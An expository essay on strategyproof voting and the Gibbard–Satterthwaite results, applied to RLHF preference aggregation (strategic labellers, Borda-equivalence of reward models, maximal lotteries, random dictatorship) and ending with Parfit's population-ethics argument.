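In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a more general result about game forms, which are games without utilities attached to the outcomes. Each player chooses a strategy, such as a ranking, a set of grades or a plan for several rounds of voting, and the strategies together determine the outcome. A strategy is dominant if it serves a player at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do. Gibbard showed that when three or more outcomes are possible and the outcome doesn't depend on chance, only a dictatorship guarantees every player a dominant strategy for each set of preferences they might have.

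The proof converts the game form into an ordinary voting rule. In the notation of Vlek's lecture slides *Allan Gibbard*, let g be the game form and let σᵢ(Pᵢ) be a dominant strategy for player i when her ranking is Pᵢ. Then define

$$v(P_1,\dots,P_n)=g\bigl(\sigma_1(P_1),\dots,\sigma_n(P_n)\bigr)$$

This rule takes rankings and returns a winner. It is strategyproof, because a false ranking would only replace a player's dominant strategy with another action. The earlier theorem therefore applies to it.

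Arrow's theorem does not apply to approval voting, in which each voter ticks as many options as she likes, but this one does. Suppose Ann ranks the options X, Y, Z. She should tick both X and Y if the contest is really between Y and Z, but only X if it is between X and Y. Both ballots are honest, but to choose between them she has to guess how other people will vote. Score voting has the same problem. Ann might sincerely give Y six points out of ten, yet do better by giving it ten or none.

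### Medians for single-peaked preferences

When preferences are single-peaked, a strategyproof rule exists. Suppose three residents want library budgets of 10, 20 and 60, and the town adopts the median, 20. The resident who wants 60 can't raise the result by asking for 150, because the median stays at 20. She could change it only by asking for less than 20, which would move it further from 60. If the town used the average instead, honest requests would give 30, and she could raise the result to exactly 60 by asking for 150.

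Moulin showed in 1980 that the median belongs to a larger family of rules. The town can add several phantom voters and take the median of all the ballots. Two phantoms at zero produce a budget of 10, the lowest of the three real requests. Two very high phantoms produce 60, the highest, and one phantom at each end gives the ordinary median. All these rules are strategyproof and treat the voters equally, and a designer can use the phantoms to make a rule more or less cautious.

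These rules avoid the impossibility result only when voters' actual preferences are single-peaked. Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting ballots that aren't single-peaked just forces voters with other preferences to misreport them.

### Paying for influence

Money provides another escape. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism asks each person what every option is worth to them, chooses the option with the highest total, and charges each person for the loss that their participation causes to the others. Suppose the true values are:

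| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Cara | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 11 |

If everybody is honest, Z wins. Z would still win without Ann, so she pays nothing and gains 2. She would prefer X, which is worth 9 to her, and could get it by claiming it was worth 20. But Ben and Cara would then receive 1 in total from X instead of 9 from Z, so Ann would pay 8. Her net gain would be 9 − 8 = 1, less than the 2 she gets by being honest.

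This works in general. If vᵢ is person i's true valuation, the others report truthfully and the mechanism picks x, her value minus her payment is

$$\sum_j v_j(x)-\max_y\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(y)$$

She cannot affect the second term. The first term is the total value of the chosen option, which the mechanism maximises if she tells the truth. If the others lie, the same argument holds with their reported values in place of their true ones.

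The mechanism has no dictator and allows any number of options. It avoids the theorem by restricting preferences to those where each person's welfare is the value they place on the outcome minus the money they pay. It also compares people's welfare in money, which favours the rich. Guo argues that standard truthful auctions fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on the prompt. The proof above assumes that each bidder has one fixed valuation, which these agents lack.

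Where no good payment rule is known, researchers can train a neural network to choose outcomes and payments. They usually use regret, the most a participant could gain by lying, to measure how well the network discourages lies. An and Du (2026) warn in their review of this work, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that measured regret can be too low because the search for the best lie may miss it. A mechanism that appears strategyproof in training can then fail against a participant who finds a more profitable lie.

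### What randomness allows

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) studies voting rules that use the ballots to set each option's probability of winning. Such a rule is strategyproof if voting honestly maximises a voter's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits her ranking. Random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, is strategyproof. So is drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them. Gibbard called both schemes unattractive, and proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of rules that use only one person's ballot and rules that restrict the winner to two fixed options.

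If there are at least three options and the rule must also never elect an option that everybody ranks below another, only random dictatorship remains. This improves on ordinary dictatorship because every voter can have the same chance of deciding, but it ignores compromises. Suppose Ann values X, Y and Z at 10, 9 and 0, while Ben values them at 0, 9 and 10. Random dictatorship gives each of them an expected value of 5, although both would get 9 from Y. Gibbard proved that if the rule must never choose a lottery when everybody would prefer another, the only strategyproof rule is dictatorship by a fixed person.

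Several attempts to soften the result have run into further impossibilities:

- Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, showed that a rule with only limited randomness is still manipulable or dictatorial if it respects unanimous choices.
- Aanund Hylland showed that letting voters report utilities instead of rankings does not get beyond random dictatorship.
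- If voters may rank options as equal, *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship is both strategyproof and efficient, even with a much weaker standard of strategyproofness.

A strategyproof lottery also cannot always elect a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. In *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, Brandt, Lederer and Romen require only a minimum probability that such an option wins. If two of m options are drawn at random and a majority vote decides between them, a Condorcet winner wins whenever it is drawn, so its probability of winning is 2/m, or only 20 per cent with ten options.

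### Making manipulation hard to compute

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed a different defence against strategic voting. Even when a voter could gain by lying, finding the right lie might take an impractical amount of computing.

They imagined a voter who knows every other ballot and wants to make X win. For many rules, including plurality and the Borda count, her task is easy. She puts X first, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that can go there without stopping X from winning. If she gets stuck, no ballot will work. But they found a rule for which the task is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The rule scores each option by the total number of victories won by the options it defeats. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved the same for the single transferable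 vote, which is used in practice and repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so a fast algorithm could still find a lie that benefits the voter in nearly every election. It also requires the number of options to grow, since with three options there are only six possible rankings and a voter can try them all.

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, asked how often manipulation succeeds when voters choose their rankings at random. Suppose that making a rule a dictatorship would require changing the winner in at least a fraction ε of profiles, and that each of the three options wins with probability at least ε. Then replacing one random voter's ballot with another random ranking helps that voter with probability at least Cε⁶/n, where n is the number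 of voters and C is a constant. The proof is an approximate version of the derivation above. If lies rarely succeed, the choice between X and Y rarely depends on Z, so one can construct a collective ranking that rarely has cycles. The quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem then imply that this ranking is close to a dictatorship or to a rule that nearly always puts the same option at the top or bottom.

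Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more options for neutral rules, which treat all options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction. This matters because many rules are not neutral. A search engine in child-safe mode, for instance, must exclude some results however highly its sources rank them. For k options and a rule that differs from every strategyproof rule on at least a fraction ε of profiles, they proved that the share of manipulable profiles is at least

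$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\,n^{67}\,k^{166}}$$

This is a polynomial bound, so manipulable profiles cannot become exponentially rare as an election grows. A computer that tries random changes to random ballots can find a successful manipulation in polynomial time. The bound is useless as a practical estimate. With ten voters and four options, the share of manipulable profiles it guarantees is less than 10⁻²⁰⁵. The original theorem already guarantees at least one manipulable profile, which is a share of about one in 6 × 10¹³. Mossel and Rácz acknowledge that their bound is not tight.

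For particular rules, the true figure can be much larger and still fall as the electorate grows. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality with n voters, the share of profiles that any single voter can manipulate is at most of order 1/√n. A strategic voter may therefore have far more opportunities to manipulate the result on a panel of a hundred people than in an electorate of a million.

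Friedgut and colleagues thought the computational defence might still hold despite average-case results, because real votes are not uniformly random and perhaps only a few voters can find a successful lie. Those are reasons to keep studying particular rules, but they don't make NP-hardness a safeguard. A defence works only if most of the cases an attacker will meet are hard, whereas an NP-hardness proof shows only that no fast method is likely to solve every case. Cryptographers have the same problem, so they rely on tasks they believe are hard for randomly generated keys. Anyone who claims to have escaped an impossibility theorem because cheating is NP-hard needs similar evidence about typical cases.

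### Dishonest feedback in AI training

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of a model's outputs. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when labellers, the people who make these comparisons, try to steer the model towards their own preferences.

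In their setting, k labellers each compare n fixed pairs of outputs. A labeller's reward from an output is a weighted sum of the output's features, using weights that are private to her. Her answers are noisy, but she is more likely to choose the output with the higher reward. A dishonest labeller answers as though she had different weights. The developer wants the model, or policy, that gives the labellers the highest average reward.

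One of their examples has two labellers and two features. Suppose Ann cares only about how detailed an answer is, and Ben only about how friendly it is. Answer A scores ½ on both features, and answer B scores ¾ for detail and 0 for friendliness. If both labellers are honest, A has a total reward of 1 and B has ¾, so a method that maximises the total chooses A. If Ann instead pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail, her apparent reward from A falls to 0. The apparent totals become ½ for A and ¾ for B, so the method chooses B. Ann's true reward rises from ½ to ¾, while Ben's falls from ½ to 0.

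Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one labeller who disagrees strongly with the others can reduce the average reward from near its maximum to almost zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Preventing this can also lower the average reward. They prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. Their proof turns each training problem into an election and applies the results of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. Randomness doesn't remove the loss. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and 0 to the others, and an eleventh answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. Random dictatorship, which picks a labeller at random and uses her favourite answer, gives an average reward of only 0.1. Labellers who all agree lose nothing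 under a dictatorship.

This theorem covers only part of the practical problem of dishonest feedback. If a perfect strategyproof method existed, labellers who care about the finished model would have no reason to lie, but a contractor who clicks at random to finish sooner, because they are paid per comparison, would still do so.

Other researchers have designed payments to make labellers honest, often based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications and use medians instead. Their method uses each labeller's comparisons to estimate the weight she gives each feature, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature separately and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all sets of medians that the margins allow.

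The guarantee also assumes that the policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. If the weights were known exactly, the method would then set each feature to its maximum when the median weight was positive and to its minimum when it was negative. With an odd number of labellers, this is a separate majority vote between two outcomes for each feature, so labellers gain nothing by lying. Ann's trick above relied on a choice between two fixed answers, the more detailed of which was less friendly. Many features of real text probably conflict in the same way.

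The method is only approximately strategyproof because it has to estimate the weights. With d features and n comparisons, the most a labeller can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover every policy that a lie might produce, whereas ordinary guarantees for RLHF need good coverage only of the best policy.

If labellers are honest, the shortfall from the best average reward is at most of the order of

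$$\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and differences in coverage. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. Going from ten labellers to a hundred would require a hundred times as many comparisons from each of them just to keep the second term constant.

The first term shrinks only because the proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as more labellers join, which need not be true. If 60 per cent of labellers like a feature slightly and 40 per cent hate it, the median stays slightly positive however many people take part. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far a weight lies from the middle, so it also ignores how strongly a minority sincerely feels. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known features and leave other rewards to future work.

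## Training one model on the preferences of many people

Honest labellers can still disagree about how long answers should be, or whether a model should speak frankly about a political party or stay neutral. A developer who trains one model on all their comparisons has to settle these disagreements. RLHF does so through the formula that turns comparisons into a reward, so RLHF is an aggregation rule even if nobody designed it as one.

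### From comparisons to a single reward

The developer pools the labellers' comparisons and trains a reward model, which gives each response y a number r(y). Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a labeller picks y over z with probability

$$P(y\succ z)=\sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the reward model gives each a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its probability is about 73 per cent. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the labellers' comparisons, where σ is the logistic function. The loss on a comparison is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the labeller's choice. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving far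 from the original model.

This formula uses one reward for everybody, so it treats a 60–40 split between labellers exactly like a single labeller who picks y 60 per cent of the time.

In 2024 Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that the resulting reward ranks responses as the Borda count would. To see why, suppose that labellers compare every pair of responses equally often and that the reward model can give each response any number. Let p(y, z) be the share of labellers who prefer y to z, with p(y, y) set to ½. When the loss is at its minimum, a tiny change in r(y) makes no difference to it, so for every y

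$$\sum_z \sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr)=\sum_z p(y,z)$$

The right-hand side counts how often labellers rank y above something else, so it is y's Borda score, apart from a constant and a change of scale. The left-hand side increases with y's reward, so ranking responses by reward must give the same order as ranking them by Borda score. An and Du point out that developers end up with this voting rule even when they intend to take no position on how to combine preferences.

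Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If a colour earns a point each time somebody ranks it above another colour, red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first. A reward model trained on these comparisons would predict that about 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 per cent do.

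Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this result counterintuitive, but red is a defensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Green's influence is harder to defend, because everybody prefers red to green, yet blue would beat red by three votes to two if green were left out of the comparisons. A developer can therefore change which response wins by choosing which other responses the labellers see.

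The rewards also depend on how often labellers compare each pair. If they compared red with blue more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, blue would get the higher reward. The match with the Borda count depends on all pairs being compared equally often, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

### Mishra's argument from Arrow's theorem

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model by RLHF while treating all labellers equally. He concludes from a theorem by Amartya Sen that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible.

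Arrow's theorem applies if we treat responses as options and labellers as voters. But it shows only that no rule has all of Arrow's properties, which leaves many rules that treat labellers equally, including the Borda count. Mishra's example shows that the choice among these rules matters. Suppose 30 per cent of labellers rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, another 45 per cent rank them Y, Z, X, and the other 25 per cent rank them Z, X, Y. Y wins under plurality. Under the single transferable vote, Z drops out and its votes go to X, which beats Y by 55 to 45. (Mishra gives the two results the wrong way round.) He recommends that developers publish their voting rule, which seems sensible regardless of the theorem.

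Standard RLHF can meet most of Arrow's conditions. It always produces a ranking, because rewards are numbers, and it accepts whatever preferences labellers have. It has no dictator if many labellers contribute similar numbers of comparisons. Under the even sampling described above, it also meets the Pareto condition, because a response that everybody prefers to another earns more Borda points. But it violates independence, as the green example showed. This violation matters more here than in an election with a fixed list of options, because nobody can list all the responses a language model might give.

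A chatbot only has to give one response, so its developer doesn't strictly need a ranking, but dropping the ranking doesn't by itself avoid the problem. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that a similar theorem covers rules that pick a single winner. They also list richer kinds of input, such as approvals, grades and numerical preferences. As with voters, these help only if the developer can compare one labeller's scale with another's.

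The relevance step of the counterfactual test also weakens Mishra's argument. He reports that about half of OpenAI's labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and that OpenAI chose GPT-4 labellers who agreed with its own researchers. Even if Arrow's theorem were false, a perfect aggregation rule would combine only that group's views, and most users would still have no say.

### Sen's liberal paradox and private settings

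Sen's theorem, from 1970, is about private matters. It shows that no rule can do all of the following:

- work for every possible set of preferences;
- never choose an option when everybody prefers some other option;
- give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each, where the options differ only in something private to that person.

Sen's example involved a prudish person, a lewd one and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. In a version with AI, Ann and Ben share an assistant that can swear in Ann's chats only (X), in Ben's chats only (Y) or in neither (Z). Ann dislikes swearing but would rather put up with it herself than let Ben enjoy it, so she ranks the options Z, X, Y from best to worst. Ben likes swearing but would most like to see Ann shocked, so he ranks them X, Y, Z.

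X and Z differ only in Ann's chats, so Ann chooses between them, and she rules out X. Y and Z differ only in Ben's chats, so Ben chooses between them, and he rules out Z. Both of them prefer X to Y, which rules out Y too, so no option is left.

Mishra's own example doesn't produce this contradiction. Two labellers rank three statements about a political party. One puts "it's complicated" first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" third. The other puts "not fascist" first, "it's complicated" second and "fascist" third. The rights that Mishra assigns, together with the Pareto condition, rule out "fascist" and "it's complicated" but leave "not fascist" available. The theorem is still true, as the swearing example shows.

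He concludes that any model trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This assumes that the model behaves the same way for everyone, but a chatbot can follow each user's own settings. Ann then switches swearing off, Ben switches it on, and the outcome is Y. Each has decided their own private matter, but both would prefer X, so private settings violate the Pareto condition.

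The conflict arises only because Ann and Ben care about each other's chats. If everybody cared only about their own, private settings would show that the conditions can be met together, since each person would get their favourite and nobody could want a change. I think a designer can reasonably ignore people's preferences about other people's private chats, so dropping the Pareto condition does little harm here. Private settings don't help with matters that aren't private, such as whether the assistant should help Ben write a threatening letter to his neighbour.

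### Reward models that cannot express every ranking

A real reward model computes the reward from features of the response, so it cannot assign an arbitrary reward to every response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a simple case they call linear social choice. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' study, and the learned reward must be too. They show that training with the Bradley–Terry loss can then violate even the Pareto condition.

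Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how their counterexample works. We can give its two features names, length and warmth, and measure each from a typical value of 0:

| Response | Length | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Ann and Cara value length and warmth equally, while Ben cares only that answers are short. Ann and Cara rank the responses A, B, C, and Ben ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison splits two to one, so by symmetry the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by as much as B's exceeds C's. A reward based on length alone produces these equal gaps, so the fitted reward does not depend on warmth.

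We can now add a near-copy of each response, with the copy of C very slightly shorter and warmer by twice as much. All three people prefer this copy to C. But the near-copies barely change the fit, so the reward still increases with length and ranks the copy below C.

A linear reward also misranks responses that differ by a large amount in the same direction, so the mistake can matter even though these two responses are almost identical. If the model later produces a response much shorter and much warmer than C, that response also gets a lower reward than C, although all three people would strongly prefer it.

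The example also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to reproduce the majority's preferences if they form a ranking.

If the developer knew each person's weights, any average that counts everyone to some degree would respect unanimous preferences, because a response that scores higher under every person's weights also scores higher under the average. But pooled comparisons don't record who made which choice, so the developer lacks this information. Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which scores each response by how many others it beats in majority votes. The rule considers only rankings that some weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it puts the highest-scoring response possible in first place, then the highest-scoring one possible in second place, and so on. The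 rule satisfies both conditions, which shows that they can be met together. However, two groups of labellers who would each get the same ranking separately may get a different one when they are pooled.

Developers would probably prefer to keep training by minimising a loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear rewards that violates the two conditions less often than the Bradley–Terry method on synthetic and real data. The algorithm doesn't eliminate the violations, and making it efficient for large numbers of responses remains an open problem.

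Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the Pareto condition can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters, since some developers use such principles to guide comparisons. Unanimity is also more likely among a few principles than among thousands of labellers.

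In their proofs, Hollender and Kraiczy first fix the size of the reward model and then construct a dataset on which it fails. This dataset has eight responses for a polynomial of degree 2 and about 1.5 billion for a network with a thousand hidden units. A smaller dataset might also work, but the theorem doesn't show that a large reward model will fail on the data a developer actually has. If the model is flexible enough to give every response in the dataset its own reward, and labellers compare all pairs equally often, the Borda result applies and the Pareto condition holds for those responses.

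Suitable data can also solve the problem. Each comparison has a direction, which shows how the features of the two responses differ, and a length, which shows by how much. A linear reward fitted to the comparisons respects every unanimous preference if three conditions hold: the directions cover all possibilities evenly, the lengths are all equal, and at least two voters have different weights. A voter's loss then depends only on the size of the learned weights and how closely their direction matches that of her own. If a change that everybody wanted lowered the learned reward, turning the learned weights towards that change would bring them closer in direction to every voter's weights and reduce everybody's loss, so that reward could not have been the best fit.

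Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but they may need new comparisons to cover all directions. Even with such data, the reward can violate pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault, because if 51 per cent of voters share one set of weights and 49 per cent share another, the condition requires the reward to follow the first group completely.

### How often majorities form cycles

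A reward model cannot reproduce a majority cycle, because its rewards always form a ranking. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if majority preferences contain no cycle, some reward represents them. They also prove that with at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

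Adding annotators alone would not produce that limit, because the chance of a cycle among three given responses stays below the 8.8 per cent derived earlier for random preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) nonetheless reports it as a limit in which the number of annotators grows.

A cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows, as a rough calculation shows. If three labellers each rank 300 responses at random, and the responses are divided into 100 separate groups of three, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. The chance that no group does is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. A cycle somewhere is therefore almost certain, even though on average 17 out of 18 groups have none.

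Adding labellers can even remove cycles from the majority's preferences. Liu and colleagues assume that each response has a popularity weight w, and that labellers rank responses from best to worst by repeatedly picking one of those remaining, with probability proportional to w. A labeller then ranks y above z with probability w(y)/(w(y) + w(z)). If the weights all differ and the list of responses is fixed, a large enough group's majority preferences will almost certainly follow the order of the weights, which has no cycles.

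A cycle among bad responses also doesn't matter if the model never gives them. When a model has to choose one response, it matters more whether some response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues show that with three labellers, the chance that such a response exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of responses n grows. They assume that the popularity weights stay within fixed limits, so no response can be vastly better than the rest. This assumption may be reasonable for a request for a poem, but not for a question with one clearly best answer.

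Dong and colleagues study how cycles interact with the features available to a reward model. They divide the model's excess loss, compared with perfect prediction of labellers' choices, into an embedding loss, which comes from responses the model cannot tell apart, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single reward can fit. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost.

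In their example, two-thirds of choices favour response A over B, two-thirds favour B over C, and two-thirds favour C over A. The best reward predicts 50 per cent for every pair, with the same total excess loss, whether or not the features distinguish A from C. If they don't, all of that loss is embedding loss. If they distinguish all three responses, it is all agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues found that the first part fell and the second rose as they used richer features on datasets about jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. The total was often lowest with a feature set of intermediate size. They conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse, but I doubt that this follows from the trade-off itself. If the richer features include all the old ones, as their theorem assumes, a reward model doesn't have to use the new ones and can do as well as before. A higher total must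 come from imperfect fitting or from extra limits on the rewards.

### Letting the model answer at random

If no response beats all the others, the model could choose at random. A maximal lottery gives each response a probability such that no other lottery is preferred to it on average. In Mishra's example, X beats Y by 10 percentage points, Y beats Z by 50, and Z beats X by 40. The maximal lottery picks X with probability 50 per cent, Y with 40 per cent and Z with 10 per cent. Against Y, for instance, it gains an average of 0.5 × 10 = 5 points from picking X and loses an average of 0.1 × 50 = 5 points from picking Z. Its gains and losses also cancel out against X and Z.

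Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, has this lottery as its target. The developer trains a model to predict how often people prefer one response to another, rather than to give each response a reward. Two language models then play a game in which each tries to produce the response that people would prefer. At equilibrium, neither can improve, and both play the maximal lottery. In the colour example, this method always answers blue, whether or not green is an option. The paper also cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only random rule that satisfies suitably adapted versions of Arrow's main conditions, so randomisation does avoid the impossibility in his theorem.

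It has several costs:

- Minorities may get nothing. Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but they also prove that it mixes responses only when no response beats all the others. Three people out of five are enough to make blue the answer every time.
- Labellers can still gain by misreporting. A maximal lottery always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, and no strategyproof lottery can do that.
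- Randomness is dangerous where one bad answer is enough. If a model answers a harmful request only 10 per cent of the time, somebody who asks 20 times has about an 88 per cent chance of getting an answer.

### A random dictatorship inside one model

Random dictatorship would give the minority in the colour example its favourite 40 per cent of the time. One way to implement it is to train a separate model for each person and pick one at random. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a single model can achieve the same result if everybody's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

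Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two responses to each question, with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The model's impact is how much its choices change each feature on average, compared with tossing a coin. A person's welfare is her own weighted sum of these changes, so two models with the same impact are equally good for everybody. They show that a single model can match the average impact of a random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, though it may give individual answers with different probabilities than the random dictatorship would.

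They also show that ordinary pooled RLHF already resembles such a lottery. If the questions in training match those in use, it has the same effect as picking a random labeller for each question and following her choice. This is consistent with the Borda result because the two results describe different ways of using the reward. If labellers split 60–40 between two responses, a model that always gives the response with the higher reward gives the majority's choice every time, while a model that samples responses at the rates the reward predicts labellers would choose them gives it 60 per cent of the time. When labellers' choices contain no noise, the sampling model is also strategyproof.

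Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can have unlimited distortion, which is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the average welfare that a method delivers. Suppose nine people each prefer A to B by 1 unit, and a tenth person prefers B to A by 10 units. Always choosing B produces a total gain of 0.5 units compared with a coin toss. Random dictatorship chooses A nine times in ten and produces a total loss of 0.4 units compared with the coin toss.

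Such extreme patterns didn't appear in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, where random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 people, some people were worse off than under a coin toss under random dictatorship, under RLHF and even when the model maximised total welfare. A developer can set a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall, but average welfare drops as the floor rises. All these figures rely on estimates of people's preferences over at most 20 features, so they miss anything those features leave out.

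Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare training methods by the same measure, distortion. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a labeller prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). When β is large, even a mild preference produces nearly consistent choices, so comparisons reveal little about how strongly anybody feels. The paper proves that Nash learning has a distortion of about β/2 for large β, and that no method can guarantee less. RLHF has a distortion of at least about β. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion can grow exponentially in β or have no limit, depending on which pairs labellers compare. For β = 10, Nash learning would guarantee roughly a fifth of the best average welfare, while RLHF might achieve a tenth or less. These are worst cases, so they don't show how either method performs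 with typical users.

### Several models in place of one

Mishra recommends building several models, each aligned with a particular group or task. Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also recommend group-specific models in *Mission Impossible*, arguing that no single model can satisfy groups with conflicting morals. In their proof, they assume only that one group accepts some action that another rejects. That doesn't prove their conclusion, because both groups might accept a different action. If no action is acceptable to both, the conclusion is true by definition.

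They also claim that, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a model that maximises welfare must divide its answers evenly among the groups' favourites and so fail everyone. But that theorem is about people misreporting their preferences, and it doesn't imply an even division. If each group accepts only its own favourite, every mixture of favourites gives the same total welfare, so a model can maximise welfare without dividing its answers evenly.

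The theorems don't apply when each person has their own model and cares only about the answers it gives them, because there is nothing to aggregate. With one model per group, the developer still has to combine the preferences of each group's members. Mishra adds that a model aligned with a group on one issue, such as racist language, may not suit its members on issues that nobody considered during training.

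Splitting the data also makes each model less accurate. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, dividing them evenly among a hundred groups makes each group's errors ten times as large. Developers could reduce these errors by training one shared model and adjusting it for each group, but they would then have to decide which behaviour to share.

Training a separate model on each person's preferences doesn't help when a decision binds everyone. Patients who need a kidney compete for the same organs, so a hospital cannot follow every patient's view of who should come first.

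## Theorems about comparing populations of different sizes

Many decisions change how many people will exist, whereas a hospital that allocates kidneys chooses between people who already exist. If a government raises the cost of childcare, for example, some couples will have fewer children (Arrhenius and Stefánsson 2019, *Population Ethics under Risk*). Climate policy also affects population size. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks whether society should promote people's total or average wellbeing, and warns that the answer makes a great difference (quoted in Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears 2021, *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*).

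An AI system whose objective ranks whole futures has to compare populations of different sizes, because futures contain different numbers of people. This is true whether or not the designer thought about it. Unlike the problems with voting, which come from disagreement between people, these contradictions can arise when one person thinks alone about what makes a future good.

### From mere addition to the repugnant conclusion

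Let a person's welfare be a number for how good her life is for her, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit presented an argument about populations like these:

| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 90 | 90,000 | 90 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 90 and 1,000 at 20 | 110,000 | 55 |
| B | 2,000 at 60 | 120,000 | 60 |

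A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off as before, plus a thousand more people whose lives are worth living. Adding them harms nobody, so A+ seems at least as good as A. B has as many people as A+, with higher total and average welfare and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. By transitivity, B is better than A.

B has twice as many people as A and two-thirds of the welfare per person, proportions that *Was lockdown life worth living?* takes from Parfit. The same argument can then be repeated starting from B. After twelve rounds, the best population has about 4.1 million people with a welfare of 0.7 each. This leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one that consists only of lives barely worth living. A single round is enough if the steps are larger, such as adding a million people with a welfare of 1 to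 A and then comparing the result with a population Z of 1,001,000 people, each with a welfare of 2.

Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of their welfare, implies the conclusion directly, since 100,000 people with welfare 1 have a higher total than A. But Parfit's argument doesn't assume total utilitarianism, so rejecting it is not enough to avoid the conclusion.

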